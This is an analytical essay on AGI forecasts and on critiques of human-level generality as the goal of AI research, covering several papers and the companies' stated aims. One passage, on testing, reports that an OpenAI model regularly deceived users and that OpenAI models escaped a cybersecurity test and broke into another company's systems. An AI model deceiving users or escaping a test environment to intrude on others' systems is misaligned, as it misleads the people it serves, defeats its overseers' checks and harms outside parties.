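AI has recently progressed faster than most people predicted. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

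Superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he also got some predictions wrong. He expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that some ability is decades away, but a weaker reason to believe in AGI by a particular date. Todd could score revenue and benchmarks because anyone can look up the numbers, and progress there has been fastest and easiest to see. Eighteen months is also short enough that most forecasters could have made the same mistake for the same reason. And if company leaders have tended to be a little early, we should trust Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 somewhat less, apart from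 the question of what he meant by AGI.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), AI researcher Ege Erdil made one of the more careful arguments that human-level AI will take longer to arrive. He argued that AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need computing power, so a million automated researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips. Tadepalli's estimate for Anthropic also suggests that extra labour speeds up research much less when the supply of chips is fixed.

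Erdil also warned that AI's success at tasks people find hard is a poor guide to how close it is to doing everything. People find mathematics difficult partly because they did not evolve to do it, whereas their abilities to see, move and cope with surprises evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Those abilities may be much harder for machines to acquire. The results from Astra and the robots fit this argument fairly well.

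The strongest reply is that AI has already overcome several obstacles that looked fundamental, including the one ARC Prize expected in efficient exploration. Better methods can also reduce the computing power needed for a given result. If automated researchers are good at finding such methods, the shortage of chips will slow them less than Erdil expects. Epoch's test suggests that two of the leading models of mid-2026 weren't yet very good at this, but it leaves open whether their successors will be.

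Erdil's forecasts are less sceptical than the argument may sound. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, when someone who started work in 2026 would be less than halfway through their career.

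## Should human-level generality be the goal at all?

Even if companies can build AGI, it may be the wrong goal. Critics argue that it lets developers put off deciding what their systems are for, and that nobody can properly test a system meant for everything. These objections are stronger against AGI as the shared goal of a whole research field than against one company's decision to pursue it, because a field benefits when people try different things.

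### Six traps

The most detailed case against the goal is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and 14 colleagues. A north-star goal is one that guides a whole field. The paper names six traps that make it hard to choose research goals well, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

The "Illusion of Consensus" is the mistake of assuming that people who use the same word want the same thing. OpenAI publicly defined AGI by what a system could do at work, while its agreement with Microsoft came to include a test based on about $100 billion of profit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when a shared word hides this kind of disagreement. They don't mind open disagreement, and point out that people have argued usefully about the meaning of privacy for years.

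"Supercharging Bad Science" argues that vague concepts produce claims that no experiment could refute. One research team treated a model's ability to link objects in a picture with their wider setting as evidence of "imagination". An experiment could refute the claim that the model can predict what lies outside the frame, but it is hard to say what result would show that the model lacks imagination.

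"Presuming Value-Neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's equation for universal intelligence. It gives the most weight to environments a short program can simulate, so caring for a confused elderly patient would count for almost nothing. Some of the same researchers had already studied disagreements about AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024).

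"Normalized Exclusion" means leaving out people who should have a say. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and the big technology companies still hadn't properly solved the problem eight years later. This example comes from a photo-sorting product, so it is evidence about exclusion in general, not about AGI. Exclusion matters for AGI because a system meant to serve everyone needs advice from many more kinds of people, but training one costs so much that a few companies make the decisions.

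The remaining two traps, "Goal Lottery" and "Generality Debt", bear most directly on what companies build.

### Choosing a goal by luck

A field falls into the Goal Lottery when it adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. The name echoes Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", the idea that neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that suited them happened to be available. Researchers also have strong career reasons to chase the top score on a popular test, even if that score is a poor measure of how useful a system is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he meant as a corrective, because researchers chase high scores on those too. The misleading comparisons that followed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this concern was justified.

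Having AGI as a goal certainly helps companies raise money and recruit. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. But a profitable goal can also be a good one, as developing cancer drugs is. To show that companies adopted AGI for reasons other than its merit, critics would have to show that the same money would have achieved more if spent on other goals, and the position paper doesn't attempt that comparison.

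The paper's main historical example also provides evidence both for and against its argument. For decades, researchers neglected neural networks while industry put its money into expert systems, which shows how badly a field can misjudge what to pursue. But expert systems came from choosing specific, useful problems, which is close to what the paper recommends. A field that funded only well-justified applications might have neglected neural networks for even longer.

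### Generality debt

Developers take on generality debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. It resembles "technical debt", the extra work programmers create for later by taking a shortcut now. The paper lists eight things researchers mean by generality, including the variety of tasks a model can do, the variety of data it can handle and its performance in situations unlike those it was trained on. A laboratory that promises "more general" AI hasn't said which of these it will improve, or why anyone needs that improvement.

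OpenAI passed over the idea of a medical product in 2020 and launched Health in ChatGPT only in 2026, when huge numbers of people were already asking ChatGPT health questions. The delay probably helped OpenAI, because GPT-3 wasn't reliable enough for medicine and users later showed the company what they wanted. The best reply to the objection is that a broad system can meet needs nobody planned for, as it did here and for the million people who used Codex for work other than software.

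OpenAI's delay in choosing specific applications later hurt it in coding. It was slow to study how programmers work with messy code, and Anthropic won many of them as customers. By spring 2026, Brockman was telling Kantrowitz that OpenAI had to pick the most important applications "because we can't focus on everything", a choice it had largely avoided in 2020.

The pursuit of generality may also have harmed some users. For years, people took medical questions to a general-purpose product that nobody had designed or tested for medical use. Surely some got help they couldn't otherwise have afforded, and some got bad advice. Defenders of general systems would have to show that the unplanned uses work well, not only that they are popular, and critics that the harm outweighed the help.

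### One distant goal or many nearer ones

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state much more specific goals, such as halving the number of fractures that small rural hospitals miss. They also recommend pursuing many goals by many methods and giving more people a part in choosing the goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data. They suggest spreading computing power more evenly instead of using most of it for AGI.

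The usual defense of the goal is that a distant aim can coordinate years of work. When Stratechery asked Altman why he personally started OpenAI, he cited a belief about building AGI that he said he still held. OpenAI worked for almost five years before it sold anything. A nearer goal, such as beating the best players at one video game, wouldn't have guided its researchers' work after they won.

The paper partly concedes this in a footnote, acknowledging that a shared goal may be crucial in some cases, such as organising a response to climate change. But governments can tell whether that response is working by measuring emissions and temperatures. Researchers pursuing AGI have a much weaker check on whether they are all working toward the same goal.

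Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field wants one overall goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI. OpenAI could adopt it without cancelling any projects, since its mission already promises to benefit all of humanity.

The paper also considers keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, and admits that this might work. It rejects the idea mainly because people like AGI as a *single* vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

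A field can pursue many goals even if each company in it pursues only one. The AGI researchers who met in Bethesda in 2006 benefited from this variety, since they could work on an unfashionable idea while most of their colleagues worked on something else. AGI is now fashionable, and those pursuing it buy many of the chips and hire many of the people that other projects need. The case for governments, universities and investors to fund a wider variety of goals is therefore stronger than it was in 2006, but it is not a reason for OpenAI in particular to stop pursuing AGI.

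### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), LeCun and three colleagues propose replacing the goal of human-level generality. Their goal is AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

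They argue that specialists outperform generalists because resources are limited. A system that spreads its effort over unlimited tasks has almost nothing left for each one. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", where getting better at one task makes a model worse at another. So they would not expect one AI to be the best at both protein folding and laundry. They accept Sutton's bitter lesson, but note that it concerns how much knowledge is built into a system. A system given very little knowledge of proteins might still do better by working only on them.

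They also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if a program has to guess the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and all possible strings are equally likely, then after 010101 the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0. A program that expects patterns to continue does no better than one that expects them to break. In the real world, patterns often continue, so the first program does much better.

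The theorem rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't need one. The argument is also not new, since *Response to Blake Richards* answers a version that Richards gave on a podcast. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves avoid the theorem by counting only tasks that people can do or would find useful, and anyone defining AGI can do the same.

This goal is at least as broad in range as AGI. The individual specialists could be narrow, but whatever produces them must be able to learn protein folding, laundry, tax law and everything else people do. Hassabis defended generality in much the same terms, as the ability to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is closest to Chollet's, and they object mainly to his use of the word "general" and his use of people as the benchmark. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*,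 goes further in this direction and treats adaptability as a stage between narrow and general AI.

AlphaFold, their main example, fits the proposal badly. It excels at its specialty, but it can't learn to do anything far from molecular biology, and people spent years designing it. It is good evidence for building specialised products but shows very little about adaptable intelligence.

The proposal differs more in what it would have companies build. A system that needs a week of practice for each new job would not meet a definition based on existing skills until it had practised most jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead judge it by how quickly it learns each job. Its owner could train 500 copies for 500 different jobs, so a laundry and a hospital would each get a specialist without paying to run skills that only the other needs.

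They also want research on more kinds of models, especially "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will develop so a system can plan. They think language models are a poor basis for long tasks because errors accumulate.

But agents built on language models can repair some of their mistakes, and Astra's quick learning on ARC-AGI-3 is the kind of adaptation the proposal is meant to measure. So at least some progress towards this goal has come from the kind of model its proponents distrust.

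Measuring how fast a system learns still requires choosing which tasks to test. A system that learned a thousand card games in a second each but took ten years to learn nursing would have a short typical learning time if most of the tasks were card games. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, so they can't yet exclude such a list. Their goal is best understood as about as broad as AGI but measured differently, though they have a real disagreement with those pursuing AGI about which models to build.

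### Tools with limited scope

Some critics want something narrower. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of general AI from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Some of these services would help develop new ones. He thought even very rapid, automated AI research could work this way, without a general agent in charge. One program might generate a chip design and another test it, and neither would need goals beyond its task.

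*Keep the Future Human* is most concerned about systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous all at once. It would have the law treat building or running one as "abnormally dangerous", so a person harmed by the system could claim full damages from any one of the companies responsible without proving carelessness. This rule wouldn't cover AlphaFold, which is very capable but neither general nor autonomous. The essay also says that passive, obedient systems tend to be more predictable than autonomous ones. On this view, a developer could keep a broad model and make it safer by limiting what it does unasked.

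Limiting an AI's breadth may do the most harm in research. A scientist looking for a new drug may need chemistry, statistics, programming and a half-forgotten paper from another field, and can't always know beforehand which specialist to ask. There is some evidence for breadth in mathematics, where Google's general model outperformed its specialised olympiad programs within a year and Astra has improved long-standing results about prime numbers.

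But those successes don't show how much breadth contributed, because the models were also trained heavily on mathematics. As with transfer between tasks, finding out would require comparing two models of the same size, both trained on mathematics but only one trained on other subjects too. Supporters of limited tools, in turn, would have to show that a collection of services can solve a problem when nobody knows at the start which services it needs.

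### Can anyone test a system with no fixed purpose?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, object to this goal on safety grounds. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their argument that the race to build AGI has produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". Engineers normally test a product under the conditions it will be used in. For example, an inspector can check that a lift carries its maximum load. If a company advertises a system for everything, testers have no defined conditions to reproduce and can't establish what people should *not* use it for. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-scoped systems instead.

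They also trace the goal to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they call by the acronym "TESCREAL" and connect to twentieth-century eugenics. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The testing objection doesn't depend on the answer, because a system needs specified limits to be tested against, whatever its designers believe.

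Random testing can miss serious failures, which supports the objection. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day. One question in a thousand is about a child's dose of medicine, and the chatbot gets all of those wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 300 questions has only about a 26% chance of including a dose question, so the chatbot would usually get a perfect score and then give out 1,000 wrong doses a day.

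A tester who knows that parents ask about doses can check those questions directly, and developers do look for particular dangers this way. Developers can also leave the model general and limit the product, as OpenAI did when it reviewed each proposed use of GPT-3 and when it required an owner's approval for a dot's purchases. The remaining risk comes from uses nobody has thought of, which are also the uses that defenders of general systems are proudest of.

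Limited scope doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Still, they could show this clearly because the program had a single task. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, puts "defining the system's purpose" before building the system and checking that it works.

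OpenAI's record in 2026 supports both sides. The company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it regularly deceived users, so testing can catch a serious fault in a very general system. But OpenAI's models also escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems, so testing can fail. To answer Gebru and Torres, developers would have to show that they find most serious faults before users do, including faults that appear only in uses they didn't anticipate.

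### Does crossing the threshold matter?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the idea of a threshold is a distraction. Their April 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to describe technologies like electricity, which transformed the world but took decades to do it. They distinguish between the invention of a method, its use in products, and the adoption of those products. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and adoption comes when law firms use the tool in large numbers.

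*AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because success was unmistakable and had immediate effects. The essay predicts that AGI will have neither property, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Brockman's "AGI era" announcement fits that prediction so far. It changed no rights under the Microsoft contract, and businesses still had to find out what Astra could do for them. But this is a weak test of the prediction, because many people doubted that Astra was AGI.

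Their more useful claim is that a model's abilities may be general, but somebody has to make them useful one field at a time. In 2025, they noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task most people find easy. OpenAI's Wallet relies on arrangements with banks and shops, which suggests they were right about the work each field requires.

According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them. Narrow tools can therefore be useful without replacing a profession. But AGI is supposed to do the rest of a radiologist's job too, and Mayo's experience isn't evidence of what would happen then.

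Some businesses have adopted AI quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about thirtyfold between early 2025 and mid-2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses take decades to start using the technology. But paying for a coding agent is much easier than reorganising a hospital around AI. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, argued in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

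Critics reply that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe isn't very normal. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI advisers. Such advisers would be close to AGI by most definitions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular because people would like it to be true, which may well be so but isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

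The disagreement depends heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless there is something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to achieve this. Narayanan still doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, a developer would often do more good by making its present models dependable than by making the next one more general.

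### What the developers say they want

OpenAI's leaders agree with some of this. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that advanced capability is only part of the job, and that turning it into tools people can use is "the bigger task". They rejected full automation because they thought it would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

This is consistent with pursuing AGI if AGI is an ability and people can choose whether to use it for automation. A family might want a helper who can do any chore without wanting to give up cooking. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish a system's capability from the power people give that system. They criticise Amodei's definition of powerful AI for mixing the two, since it covers both proving theorems and giving people instructions.

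OpenAI can't make this choice for everyone. If one firm keeps people in charge of decisions that an AI could make as well for a tenth of the price, a rival that lets the AI decide can undercut it. Altman and Pachocki seem to recognise the problem. They describe the incentives of commercial and national competition as hard to escape, and want an international organisation that could help countries slow the most advanced development when necessary. The future they prefer may depend on such an organisation, which doesn't exist yet, but they aim to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

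### A fairer comparison

A direct trial would help more than another argument about definitions. A group of hospitals could give two teams the same budget for two years. One team would adapt a general model, and the other would build narrow tools for problems the staff had chosen. The hospitals would compare patients' health, serious errors and the staff time each team's tools required, including time spent checking their output. They would also record any valuable uses that neither team had planned.

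A model's benchmark scores don't tell anyone whether a product is useful, as Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Two agents might each get 90% of their tasks right. If one always fails on the same kind of task, staff can learn to do that part themselves, but if the other fails unpredictably, they have to check everything.

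The team behind the general system would have a good case if the value of the system's unplanned uses outweighed the extra errors and supervision. If nearly all the system's value came from jobs the staff had already asked for, the hospitals could have bought limited tools and avoided testing everything else a general system can do.
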